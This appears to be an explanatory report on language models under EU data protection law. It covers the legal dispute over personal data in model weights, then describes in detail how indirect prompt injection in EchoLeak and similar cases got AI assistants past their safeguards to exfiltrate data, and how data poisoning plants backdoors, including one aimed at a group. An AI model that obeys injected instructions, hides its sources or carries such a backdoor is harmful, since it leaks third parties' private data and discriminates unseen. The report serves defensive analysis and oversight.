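*Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a paper by Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI), argues that language models contain no personal data. Models split text into fragments, so the invented name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and the weights record only how such fragments tend to follow one another. In the authority's view, neither the fragments nor the weights relate to a particular person in the way that an exam answer or a vehicle number does. Denmark's authority took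 a similar position in 2023, comparing a model to a statistical report.

This argument seems too broad. Computers store all text as numbers that mean nothing individually, yet a case file stored this way is still personal data. In response to a related comparison with encryption, HmbBfDI notes that no key restores a model's whole training set. That is correct, but some parts can be restored, and the woman whose new address is among them is still exposed.

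*Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that models can be personal data. It also cites work showing that researchers can alter specific facts in a model. That finding is hard to reconcile with HmbBfDI's position that nobody can adjust individual parameters without putting the whole model at risk.

HmbBfDI's argument about effort is stronger. Under the case law of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), data are not personal if identifying someone would require illegal means or disproportionate time, cost and labour. Extraction takes expertise, may be illegal in Germany and, according to HmbBfDI, requires the original training data to check the results. The ChatGPT experiment weakens this argument because it cost about $200 and used public text for checking, but the finding that even an easy target might take 230,000 attempts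 supports it. The evidence differs from model to model and from person to person, so any general rule is hard to defend.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, rejected a general rule in December 2024. The Irish authority had asked whether a model trained on personal data always counts as anonymous. According to the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), it does not, because personal data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters. A model is anonymous only if two probabilities are insignificant for every person in the training data:

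- that someone extracts personal data about that person directly from the model, and
- that someone obtains such data from the model's answers, deliberately or by accident.

Authorities have to consider all the means anyone is reasonably likely to use. They may accept less testing for a model that only employees can reach than for one that anybody can download. The opinion names differential privacy among the useful measures and lists attacks to test against, including all three described here. According to the opinion, passing a test is evidence of resistance to that attack only. Whether or not its model passes, a company without adequate documentation can be found to have failed to demonstrate compliance.

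The requirement covers every person in the data, so one extractable phone number means that the model is not anonymous. This protects people well, but it burdens anyone who uses a large general-purpose model, since such models almost certainly contain facts about at least some identifiable people. The opinion reduces this burden by allowing a company to use a model that another company developed, provided that it has appropriately checked that the developer did not process personal data unlawfully. HmbBfDI, by contrast, holds that unlawful training does not affect whether a later user may run the model.

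The same factual question arises in copyright law. Ahmed and colleagues note that a German court ruled in *GEMA v OpenAI* that text memorised in a model can itself be an infringing copy, though the ruling was under appeal when they wrote. The legal test in copyright law is different, but the court did not accept that text disappears once it becomes parameters.

### How EDPS v SRB and the 2026 proposals affect the dispute

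The CJEU has not decided whether a language model contains personal data, but it clarified the concept of personal data in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of a failed Spanish bank and sent some to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) holds that coded data are not necessarily personal data for everyone, because a recipient may have no way to identify the people concerned. It also holds that the SRB should still have told people about the transfer, since its duty to inform them depended on whether it could identify them when it collected the comments.

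If the same reasoning applies to models, the same weights could be personal data for the software company, which has the case files, but anonymous for a foreign laboratory without the files or any other way to identify the applicants. This gives some support to developers who want their models treated as anonymous, but only for particular recipients. The housing office must still tell applicants at the outset who will receive their data.

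The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) explain this approach in detail. A company that processes data for another organisation has to adopt that organisation's perspective, so the cloud company cannot call the weights anonymous if they are personal data for the office. A company must also treat data as personal if it is likely to pass the data on to someone who can identify the people in it. Publishing a model's weights is therefore risky, because a former partner or a journalist may recognise someone the publisher could not.

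The guidelines also set out when an inference counts against anonymity. If an authority cannot trace how the inference arose, it can compare results from the original data set *D* with results from a copy *D′* that lacks one person's records, say John Smith's. An inference about him that works equally well without his records comes from knowledge about the population, but if it works only with them, the data relate to him. Membership inference and differential privacy use the same comparison. Retraining a large model for each person would be impractical, so a company may also show that someone could have drawn the inference from general knowledge.

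On this test, the landlord's guess about a disability would probably not show that the model contains the applicant's data, because the applicant was never in the training set. The guess would still be personal data about him.

Base rates also matter. The EDPB requires only enough confidence to single people out and treat them differently, not certainty. A flag that is right 34% of the time might be enough for a cautious landlord choosing among forty applicants, though a court might require more confidence.

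The EDPB's draft guidelines weaken two of the arguments from Hamburg. The EDPB accepts that people generally obey the law, unless there is evidence of a concrete risk that someone will use illegal means, and it lists cybercriminals and rogue employees among the people who may need to be considered. It also expects AI agents to reduce the time and money needed to identify people, so a model that counts as anonymous today may not count as anonymous later. Inside Privacy (2026) reports that the public consultation on the draft ran until 30 October 2026. Separate EDPB draft guidelines (2026) on collecting training data from websites treat measures against memorisation and against attacks on models as relevant safeguards.

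Legislators have considered changing the definition of personal data. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a new definition in its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, partly to reflect the court's rulings on coded data. A draft from the member states dated 20 February 2026 deleted the proposed definition, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The member states settled their position in October, as the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Their position keeps the GDPR's existing definition and adds standards for replacing names with codes, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The Council still has to negotiate the final text with the European Parliament.

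## EchoLeak: hidden instructions that make an assistant disclose data

An AI assistant can disclose personal data that its model never memorised, because it reads emails and documents while it works. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security reported a flaw that allowed this in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. An attacker could send an employee one email and later receive data from that employee's messages and files, without the employee clicking on anything. Aim named the flaw EchoLeak, and it is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the international register of software flaws.

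### Instructions and data in one stream of text

EchoLeak relied on indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in content that an AI system will read. Suppose a caseworker asks an assistant to summarise a letter. The assistant combines the request and the letter into a single text for the model, as Microsoft (2025) explains in *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*. If a sentence in the letter looks like a request, the model may carry it out. The attacker can hide that sentence from human readers, for example in white type on a white page, but the attack also works with an ordinary text file.

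Prompt injection is possible because nothing in a language model's design marks some tokens as instructions and others as material to work on, according to David C (2025), a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. He therefore thinks it is dangerous to compare prompt injection with SQL injection, the flaw that let CodeWall into McKinsey's database. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command. A language model has no separate place to put the text. David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly. OpenAI has also said that a full solution is unlikely, according to Ofonagoro (2026), in *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Hijack a Victim's Session*.

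An injected instruction does not always lead to a leak. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three conditions that together let an attacker steal data:

- The assistant has access to private data.
- It reads content that an attacker can control.
- It has some way to send data out.

An assistant that searched the housing office's mailboxes and case files would meet the first condition by design, and the second because anyone can write to the office. It could meet the third, which is easier to overlook, by displaying an image. If its answer includes an image stored on another website, the caseworker's browser requests it as soon as the answer appears. The image's web address can contain almost any text, so if it ends in an applicant's phone number, the request sends that number to whoever runs the site.

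### How the attack got past Copilot's safeguards

Copilot answers an employee's questions by searching their mailbox, files, internal websites and Teams chats, then adding what it finds to the prompt. Outsiders cannot ask it questions, but they can email the employee, and Copilot searched those emails along with the employee's other documents.

The attacker first had to get the email into the search results. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) reports that Aim's researchers wrote one long message with sections on many ordinary office subjects, such as leave and training new staff, so that some section was likely to match whatever the employee later asked about. The message also included an instruction for its reader to build a web address from the most sensitive information available. Microsoft had several safeguards that should have stopped this.

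| Safeguard | How the attack got past it |
|---|---|
| A classifier looked for injected instructions in incoming text. | The email read like a note to a colleague and never mentioned AI. |
| A filter removed links to outside sites from Copilot's answers. | The filter missed a less common way of writing the same link. |
| The employee would have to click on the link. | Copilot put the address in an image, which the browser loads by itself. |
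| The browser loaded images only from approved sites. | A Teams service on the approved list would fetch other addresses on request. |
| Copilot normally names the documents it used. | The email asked its reader not to mention it. |

This attack is usually called "zero-click" because the employee did not have to open the email or click on anything. The employee did, however, have to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email. The leak was limited to the information Copilot was processing at the time: the conversation so far, the documents it had fetched for that question, and details such as the names of the user and the organisation. An attacker could not extract a whole mailbox with one email, but could obtain the item that the model identified as most sensitive.

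### Microsoft's rating, repair and statement

Security organisations rate the severity of flaws from 0 to 10. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists two ratings for EchoLeak: 9.3 (critical) from Microsoft and 7.5 (high) from the US National Vulnerability Database. Both assume that the attacker needs no account, the user need not act, and the loss of confidentiality is high. Only Microsoft's rating includes an effect beyond the flawed component and a low loss of integrity. Under the standard formula, the wider effect alone raises the score from 7.5 to 8.6, and the loss of integrity raises it to 9.3.

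Microsoft's rating seems the better description, because the attack extracted data by manipulating Copilot's output. The employee asked a question and got a response that an outsider had partly written. A rating that records only the extraction omits this manipulation.

Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft made a first repair in April but found further problems in May. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) dates the full repair to that month. Microsoft made the repair on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Adir Gruss, a co-founder of Aim, considered the delay unusually long. He said Microsoft had needed time to bring in the right teams and explain a new kind of flaw to them (Goldman, 2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*).

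Aim proved that the theft was possible, and Microsoft thanked it for reporting the issue "before our customers were impacted". The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation. Reddy and Gujral write that somebody had "weaponized" prompt injection against a live product, but they also report no evidence of attacks on real users.

An absence of complaints would be weak evidence that no data was stolen, since a victim would have seen at most a broken image. Microsoft's records are more useful because the stolen data would have passed through its Teams service, but customers have to rely on Microsoft's account of what those records contain. Ravia adds that no setting available to a customer's administrators could have prevented the attack.

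### Later cases in other assistants

Researchers had found similar leaks before EchoLeak, and Willison lists more than a dozen affected products since April 2023. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier email attack on Copilot itself, which, unlike EchoLeak, required the employee to click a link. Microsoft fixed that vulnerability in July 2024.

Researchers have kept finding new cases since. In ShadowLeak, the security company Radware hid instructions in an email to someone who had connected Gmail to ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. The tool visited the attacker's address from OpenAI's servers, so the request might never appear in the records of the victim's employer, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that OpenAI told Radware it had fixed the flaw on 3 September 2025, and that Radware saw no evidence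 that attackers had used it. Willison's *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* describes several of the other cases in the table.

| Case | Where the attacker put the instructions | How data could leave |
|---|---|---|
| ShadowLeak, ChatGPT Deep Research (2025) | Hidden text in an email | The tool opened a web address. |
| ForcedLeak, Salesforce Agentforce (September 2025) | A form for sales enquiries | An image loaded from an approved site whose registration had lapsed, so the researchers could buy it. |
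| Notion 3.0 (September 2025) | White text in a PDF | A search tool also accepted web addresses. |
| Claude chat (July 2026) | A web page | The assistant followed a chain of links that spelled out the answer letter by letter. |

In the Claude case, Anthropic let the assistant open only addresses that the user had typed or a web search had returned. This rule stopped the assistant from building an address out of private data. But the assistant could also follow links on pages it had already opened, so a researcher built a site with a link for every letter and got the assistant to spell out the user's name, home city and employer by following them. Anthropic has since blocked this method.

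Lists of approved destinations were repeatedly a weak point. The designers had trusted the Teams service, the lapsed Salesforce site and, in a January 2026 attack on Claude Cowork, Anthropic's own file storage, but an attacker could receive data through all three.

A ChatGPT flaw reported in September 2026 also relied on injection, combined with a second weakness. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* describes Check Point Research's demonstration. ChatGPT runs each user's code in a separate container, a sealed-off working area. Different users' containers could not contact one another, but they could all store text in one internal service for installing software. The attacker left instructions there and used a planted prompt or a shared conversation to get the victim's ChatGPT to read them. ChatGPT then fetched the victim's email and left it in the same service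 for the attacker to collect, while answering the victim's question as usual. OpenAI has blocked this route.

### Attempts outside the laboratory

All of these cases were demonstrations by researchers. There is also evidence of real attempts, but it concerns other aims.

Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes attacks on bait servers that the security company had set up to look like exposed AI systems. Attackers sent prompts meant to make AI agents run commands, and the successful sessions ended with cryptocurrency-mining software. Wiz did not capture the prompts and reconstructed their likely form from what the servers did. The attackers sent the prompts directly to the agents, without hiding them in a document, and showed no interest in personal data.

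The other example is commercial: in February 2026 Microsoft said that companies had hidden instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. When a reader clicked on one, their assistant also received an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Thwarts AI Prompt Injection Attacks Aimed To Manipulate AI Engines* (2026). This attack manipulates outputs without extracting data. The user could get biased answers to later questions about, say, insurance for months.

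The shortage of known theft victims is only mildly reassuring, because someone who took a few emails this way would leave less evidence than someone who mined cryptocurrency.

### How often attacks succeed

Microsoft distinguishes defences that make an attack less likely to work from defences that guarantee a particular attack will fail. The first kind includes classifiers like the one that missed Aim's email. It also includes marking outside text with special characters and telling the model not to follow any instructions between them.

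Developers often test such defences against a fixed set of known attacks, which makes the defences look stronger than they are. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) instead let the attacker study each defence and adapt to it. It tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get round a model's restrictions. For most of the defences, the attack success rates reported from the original tests were near zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

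Models have since become much harder to fool, at least on standard tests. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models have saturated the common tests, which now reveal few weaknesses. Results still vary a lot with the setting and the number of attempts.

| Model or product | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (late 2025) | Strong attacks by the testing firm Gray Swan | 4.7% succeeded at the first attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100 |
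| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | A restricted coding task | None of 200 attempts succeeded |
| Claude Opus 4.6, with safeguards | Operating a computer through its screen | 57.1% succeeded by the 200th attempt |
| Claude Code in auto mode (summer 2026) | 72 scenarios, ten runs each | None of 720 attempts succeeded |
| GPT-6 Sol (October 2026) | OpenAI's test of indirect injection | The model resisted 97.13% |

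The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the Opus 4.6 figures come from VentureBeat. The GPT-6 Sol figure comes from Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026).

Repeated attempts raise an attacker's chance of success, but by less than they would if each attempt were independent. If every attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be *1 − (1 − 0.047)¹⁰⁰*, or about 99%. The measured figure was 63%, so attacks probably succeed quickly on some tasks and almost never on others. An attacker can also target many people once each. If the GPT-6 Sol result held for real emails, an attack sent to 1,000 employees would succeed about 29 times.

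An outside firm commissioned by Anthropic recorded no successes in 720 attempts. Willison would like to believe the result but has asked for more independent confirmation. When *n* independent trials produce no successes, the true rate could still be as high as about *3/n* with 95% confidence, which is 0.4% for 720 trials. But the test ran each of 72 scenarios ten times, and runs of the same scenario are not really independent. Counting only the 72 scenarios raises the limit to about 4%. Both limits apply only to attacks like those in the test. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that within weeks the researcher Johann Rehberger designed a different kind of attack, which succeeded roughly 60 to 80% of the time on a small sample. His web page made no harmful request, but it was set up so that the model's ordinary way of solving a problem ran the attacker's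 file.

The newest models are also vulnerable. The security company PromptArmor says its benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, is the only known benchmark that includes successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in finding them.

### Limiting what the assistant can do

Microsoft relies on asking the user to approve each risky action where other measures fall short, but this depends on users paying attention. Willison describes a study for Anthropic in which 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent that requested permission to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused, while Anthropic's automatic check would have blocked 89% of those commands. Caseworkers who approve dozens of routine actions a day would probably do no better than the testers.

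A stronger approach accepts that some injections will succeed and limits the damage they can do. David C quotes the rule that a model processing text from someone should have no more privileges than that person. An assistant reading a stranger's email would have no access to case files. This would have stopped EchoLeak, but it would also prevent the assistant from checking a landlord's letter against the tenant's file, which is the kind of work the office wants from it.

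CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, is meant to keep more of that usefulness. Suppose a caseworker asks the assistant to write to an applicant about missing documents.

1. One model sees only the caseworker's request and turns it into a short program: open the file, list the missing documents, write to the address on file.
2. Another model reads the applicant's letters and extracts the facts that the program needs. It cannot use any tools.
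3. Ordinary software runs the program. It records where each piece of data came from and checks fixed rules before every action, such as never sending case data to an address that arrived in an outside email.

An instruction hidden in a letter cannot add a step to the program, because the model that writes the program never receives the letter's text. On AgentDojo, a standard set of office-style tasks, a system with CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, against 84% for an unprotected system. Someone also has to write the rules and keep them up to date. For files about evictions and illness, completing seven fewer tasks in a hundred seems a reasonable trade-off for this protection.

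In June 2026, OpenAI introduced a simpler defence called Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that restricts outgoing requests. Willison approves because the restriction does not depend on a model's judgement. He also infers that ChatGPT's default settings do not reliably stop a determined attacker.

These designs protect against extraction much better than against manipulation. OpenAI warns that in Lockdown Mode an injection could still affect the accuracy of an answer. CaMeL's tool-less model can still output a false fact if it reads a misleading letter. This is a serious limit for the housing office, because its main system has to read each application to score it. Blocking every route by which data could leave would protect the files, but a hidden sentence in a medical certificate could still raise a score, just as hidden text in a CV can influence hiring software.

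### People who never used the assistant

EchoLeak could have exposed the data of people besides the employee who uses Copilot, because a mailbox consists largely of what others have written. Radware's demonstration of ShadowLeak searched emails about human resources for employees' names and addresses, and the Salesforce attack collected the email addresses of people who had made sales enquiries. These people's data could be taken even if they had no account with the assistant.

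In the housing office, a support worker might email a caseworker the new address of the woman who left a violent partner. That email is a private communication, which Article 7 of the Charter protects. The woman and the support worker may not know that the office uses an AI assistant, and neither can switch it off. The former partner already knows her name and which office handles her case, so he could send the email with the hidden instructions himself.

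If the address leaked, the office could defend its security by arguing that Microsoft's safeguards were standard and that no setting would have stopped the attack. A court could still ask why the assistant needed access to that mailbox. David C advises that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model. The office could let the assistant search the benefit rules, which contain nobody's address, and leave caseworkers to read the letters themselves.

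## Poisoned training data: the 250-document experiment

In data poisoning, an attacker adds or changes training data, which can alter the model's weights and affect everyone who uses the model. The effect lasts longer than that of a hidden instruction in an email, which influences an AI assistant only while it is reading that email. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body) and the Alan Turing Institute (Britain's national institute for data science and AI) reported that about 250 poisoned documents could plant hidden behaviour in every model they tested. Larger models did not need more poisoned documents, although they trained on far more text.

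### Ways into the training data

Developers train language models largely on text from the public web, so anyone who publishes a page or comments on one may contribute to the next model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), which reports the experiment, cites an estimate that an attacker could tamper with up to 6.5% of the text on Wikipedia.

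Outsiders could also get text into the housing office's own training data. Kiribuchi and colleagues assume that organisations keep retraining their models on data from everyday use. If the software company retrained its model each year on newly closed files, applicants would be writing part of the training data. Applicants could not choose the caseworker's decision, which the model learns to imitate, but a dishonest caseworker could influence both the file and the decision.

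Suppliers have the easiest access. The software company started from a model that someone else had trained, and it might also buy extra case files from a data company. In the Microsoft study *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that poisoned data sets and copies of models can make coding agents run an attacker's commands. Katie Paxton-Fear, a security lecturer in Manchester, poisoned an open-weight model in about an hour for under $100, according to TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026).

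Anand (2026), in *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning*, separates attacks that damage a model's performance generally from attacks that produce an output the attacker has chosen. The chosen output may appear always or only on a signal, which gives three possible results:

- General degradation makes the model worse at everything. If someone scrambled the decisions in thousands of case files, all the scores would become unreliable, and caseworkers would probably notice.
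- A targeted false belief makes the model wrong about one subject. It might learn that people with a certain residence permit cannot claim housing benefit, and give all of them low scores.
- A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Without the trigger, the model works normally.

A supplier can also insert false information into a model by editing its weights directly. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes changing 1.1% of a model's weights to insert incorrect medical facts, while the model's performance on other medical tasks stayed the same.

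### How the experiment worked

Souly and colleagues tested whether a larger training set protects a model by diluting the poisoned documents. They trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently, so the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest.

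The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 of these documents through each model's training data. It also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, and repeated every run three times, producing 72 models.

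To detect gibberish, the team measured perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. For a text of *n* tokens with loss *ℓ(x)*, perplexity is *e^(ℓ(x)/n)*. The team compared the perplexity of each model's output after 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger added at the end of each passage. A rise of more than 50 with the trigger meant the text had clearly broken down.

The rise exceeded 200 in models of every size by the end of training with 250 or 500 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. Doubling or halving the amount of clean text made little difference to how many poisoned documents a model had to be trained on before the backdoor appeared.

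### Why percentages mislead

Earlier studies usually described an attack by the share of the training data the attacker controlled. For *N* poisoned documents of *t* tokens each in a training set of *D* tokens, that share is *N · t / D*. The poisoned documents in this experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000.

The last column below shows how many documents an attacker would need if the share mattered, taking the smallest model as the starting point.

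| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed to keep the share at 0.0035% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 5,400 |

In every case, 250 poisoned documents were enough. Under an earlier experiment's assumption that attackers need 0.1% of the training data, an attack on the largest model would take about 155,000 documents. Measuring the threat as a percentage makes a large model look safer as its training set grows, but a larger training set also gives attackers more places to put their text.

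One plausible reason is that ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so training on more of it does little to undo what the model learned from the poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues also note that larger models need fewer examples to learn.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in fine-tuning, which is closer to the housing office's situation. The team trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless they included a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the attack's success. The office therefore cannot assume that 40,000 case files would protect its model better than 4,000.

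### Larger models and worse behaviour

Gibberish is a fairly harmless result, and probably an easy one to teach. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the finding holds for more harmful behaviour, such as bypassing safeguards, or for models above 13 billion parameters. Leading commercial models are much larger. The experiment stopped before post-training, the stage in which developers turn a model that continues text into a useful assistant. In a separate test, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language to German.

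Anthropic adds that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any text into the training data. Someone who could guarantee that one web page would be included could make that page longer.

A later experiment showed that a backdoor can survive post-training in some small models. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned 0.1% of the text that three models first learned from, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that operate a computer. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking piece of text, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, produced the attacker's harmful command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of the test requests, compared with 13.1% for the smallest model. With a rare string as the trigger, even the largest model reached only 10.5%.

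The 0.1% share amounted to 100 million tokens, over 200 times the amount of poison in the 250 documents. The attack still worked occasionally with about 500,000 tokens, close to the amount in those documents. Harmful behaviour may therefore take more poison than gibberish does. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* names this as a central open question.

### False medical information

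In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study of a targeted false belief, Alber, Yang and colleagues put false medical information into a popular training data set, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary from a US health agency. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that the false information made up 0.001% of the data. Harmful answers to prompts designed to provoke them rose by 4.8%, but the models' scores on standard language benchmarks stayed the same.

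Benchmarks did not detect the change because they test general ability. A model can do well on thousands of questions and still give dangerous advice on the one subject the attacker chose.

The team proposed checking the model's answers against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relations such as which drug treats which disease. The check caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, and roughly one in five of its warnings was a false alarm. Nobody needs to find the poisoned data first. But the check depends on a reliable list of facts, and no such list shows whether a family deserves a priority score of 31 or 82. Carew, a physician who reviewed the study, considers its use of a single training data set a significant limitation.

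### When clean data strengthens the poison

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data can strengthen a poison. Researchers had generally expected clean data to weaken a poison or leave it unchanged.

The researchers told a small language model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. A fresh copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 ordinary lists that the model had written for other users. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

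An image classifier behaved similarly. The team added a white patch to 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all "7". After training on these and some correctly labelled pictures of other digits, the classifier mistook 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s for 7s. Adding 9,000 clean pictures of the digits 0 to 4 to the training data raised this share to 60.5%.

The likely explanation is that the clean examples provide a contrast. In the poisoned lists, Michael's name always appears together with the task of continuing a list of numbers, so the model cannot tell which of the two goes with German. The ordinary lists show that the task does not, which leaves the name. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple formula for *L*, the strength of the backdoor:

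*L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q · n_c))*

Here *nₚ* is the number of poisoned examples, *n_c* is the number of clean ones, and *q* measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* describe how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With the team's illustrative values (*a* = 50, *c* = 1,500) and *q* = 1, adding 100,000 clean examples to 5,000 poisoned ones raises *L* from about 3% to 76%. If the clean data are unrelated (*q* = 0), *L* stays at 3%.

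This makes it less reliable to test a purchased data set by training a small model on it alone. The software company might see nothing unusual, then combine the data set with the office's 40,000 case files, which could provide the contrast that activates the backdoor. Testing the final mixture would be better, but the tests would still have to include the trigger.

The evidence comes from fine-tuning two small language models and from one image classifier. It does not contradict the 250-document experiment, in which every model had already trained on plenty of ordinary text without the trigger.

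### A backdoor against one group of applicants

Suppose the housing office adds a model that rejects applications it classifies as ineligible, and someone at a data supplier has poisoned its training data. The model rejects applicants with a disability if their application contains the standard opening sentence of one advice centre's letters. Otherwise it processes their applications normally. The sentence has no effect on applications from people without a disability.

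*BadFair* (Xue, Lou and Zheng, 2024) showed that this kind of backdoor is possible. The attacker adds the trigger to training examples from the target group and changes their labels, then adds it to examples from other groups without changing their labels. The model learns to respond to the trigger only in examples from the target group.

In one test, the poisoned model had to recognise abusive comments, and the attack made it classify abuse about Jewish people as harmless. Without the trigger, its accuracy was 88.4%, against 89.3% for a clean model. The difference in its accuracy for the two groups was about 3 percentage points without the trigger and 45.5 with it.

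An audit of the housing office's screening model could easily miss such a backdoor. Suppose the office receives 10,000 applications a year from eligible people, 2,000 of them from people with a disability, and the model normally accepts 90% of applicants both with and without a disability. Forty of the 2,000 applications from people with a disability contain the advice centre's sentence. The backdoor makes the model reject all 40, when it would otherwise have wrongly rejected about four.

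| | Without the backdoor | With the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy for all applicants | 90% | 89.6% |
| Accuracy for applicants with a disability | 90% | 88.2% |
| Accuracy for applicants with a disability whose application contains the sentence | 90% | 0% |

The average accuracy hardly changes. An ordinary bias audit compares the first two rows, and a gap of 1.8 points between people with and without a disability would look like chance in a sample of a few hundred files. If the auditors wrote their own test applications, they would probably never use the sentence and so would find no gap.

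Someone who already suspected the sentence could confirm the problem in minutes by submitting the same application with and without it. But there are too many possible phrases to test them all, and a backdoor might require several phrases together.

A rejected applicant is in a worse position than the auditors. Like the families pushed down the list by an altered system prompt, she sees only her own result, and she does not know that the advice centre's letter caused it. Even a complete version history would show nothing wrong, because nobody changed the system prompt or the weights after the office bought the system.

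It would therefore be hard for her to use her rights to non-discrimination and an effective remedy under Articles 21 and 47 of the Charter. The advice centre is most likely to notice, since it sees many clients' results, but it could show only a pattern and probably not that anyone had planted it. A court applying the reasoning in the Bulgarian tax case could ask the office how it had checked its supplier. The AI Act also lists data poisoning among the attacks that high-risk systems must address.

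The laboratory attack did need a lot of access. Its main comparison used a poisoning rate of 15%, equivalent to 6,000 of the office's 40,000 files. A supplier could poison that many files, but an outsider could hardly do so.

Routine retraining would not necessarily remove the backdoor either. Luo and Shu (2026), in *Anchoring Bias*, designed a backdoor for models that read both images and text, assuming the attacker had trained the model before publishing it. On a set of medical images, the gap between groups on triggered inputs was still above 27 points after two rounds of further training, while without the trigger it stayed below 1.5. Standard defences reduced the gap but did not remove it. Replaying old examples, a common way to keep a model from forgetting what it learned earlier, made the attack stronger.

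### What detection can find

The evidence from outside the laboratory is much weaker. *Data poisoning*, a guide by the security company Vectra AI, found no figure for how often poisoning happens in any of the surveys it checked. Figueroa, writing for the bug-bounty programme 0DIN, reports a case in a commercial model, and the security company Lakera says social-media posts turned a Twitter handle into a trigger in another. Neither report includes a controlled comparison like the one Souly and colleagues made, so other explanations remain possible.

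Attackers have motive and opportunity. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes activists who openly want to spoil training data, though this does not prove that they have succeeded. Vectra AI reports that in May 2026 researchers found malware in the most popular trending model repository on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The malware was not poisoned training data, but the incident shows that an attacker can reach many developers through a shared model. ByteDance has confirmed that an intern sabotaged its model training, so attacks can also come from inside a company.

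The lack of confirmed backdoors is only weak evidence that they are rare, because a model with a well-made backdoor behaves normally until someone uses the trigger. Most attackers may also prefer simpler methods, such as stealing a password.

In tests by Xue and colleagues, two existing detectors correctly classified between 94% and 99% of models when the backdoor affected everyone, but only 54% and 58% when it targeted one group. Guessing would have scored 50%. Of the 50 models poisoned with the targeted backdoor, one detector caught 6 and the other caught 9. A version that searched for triggers group by group correctly classified 70% of models in a small test of 20, but it requires the auditor to guess which characteristic the attacker chose.

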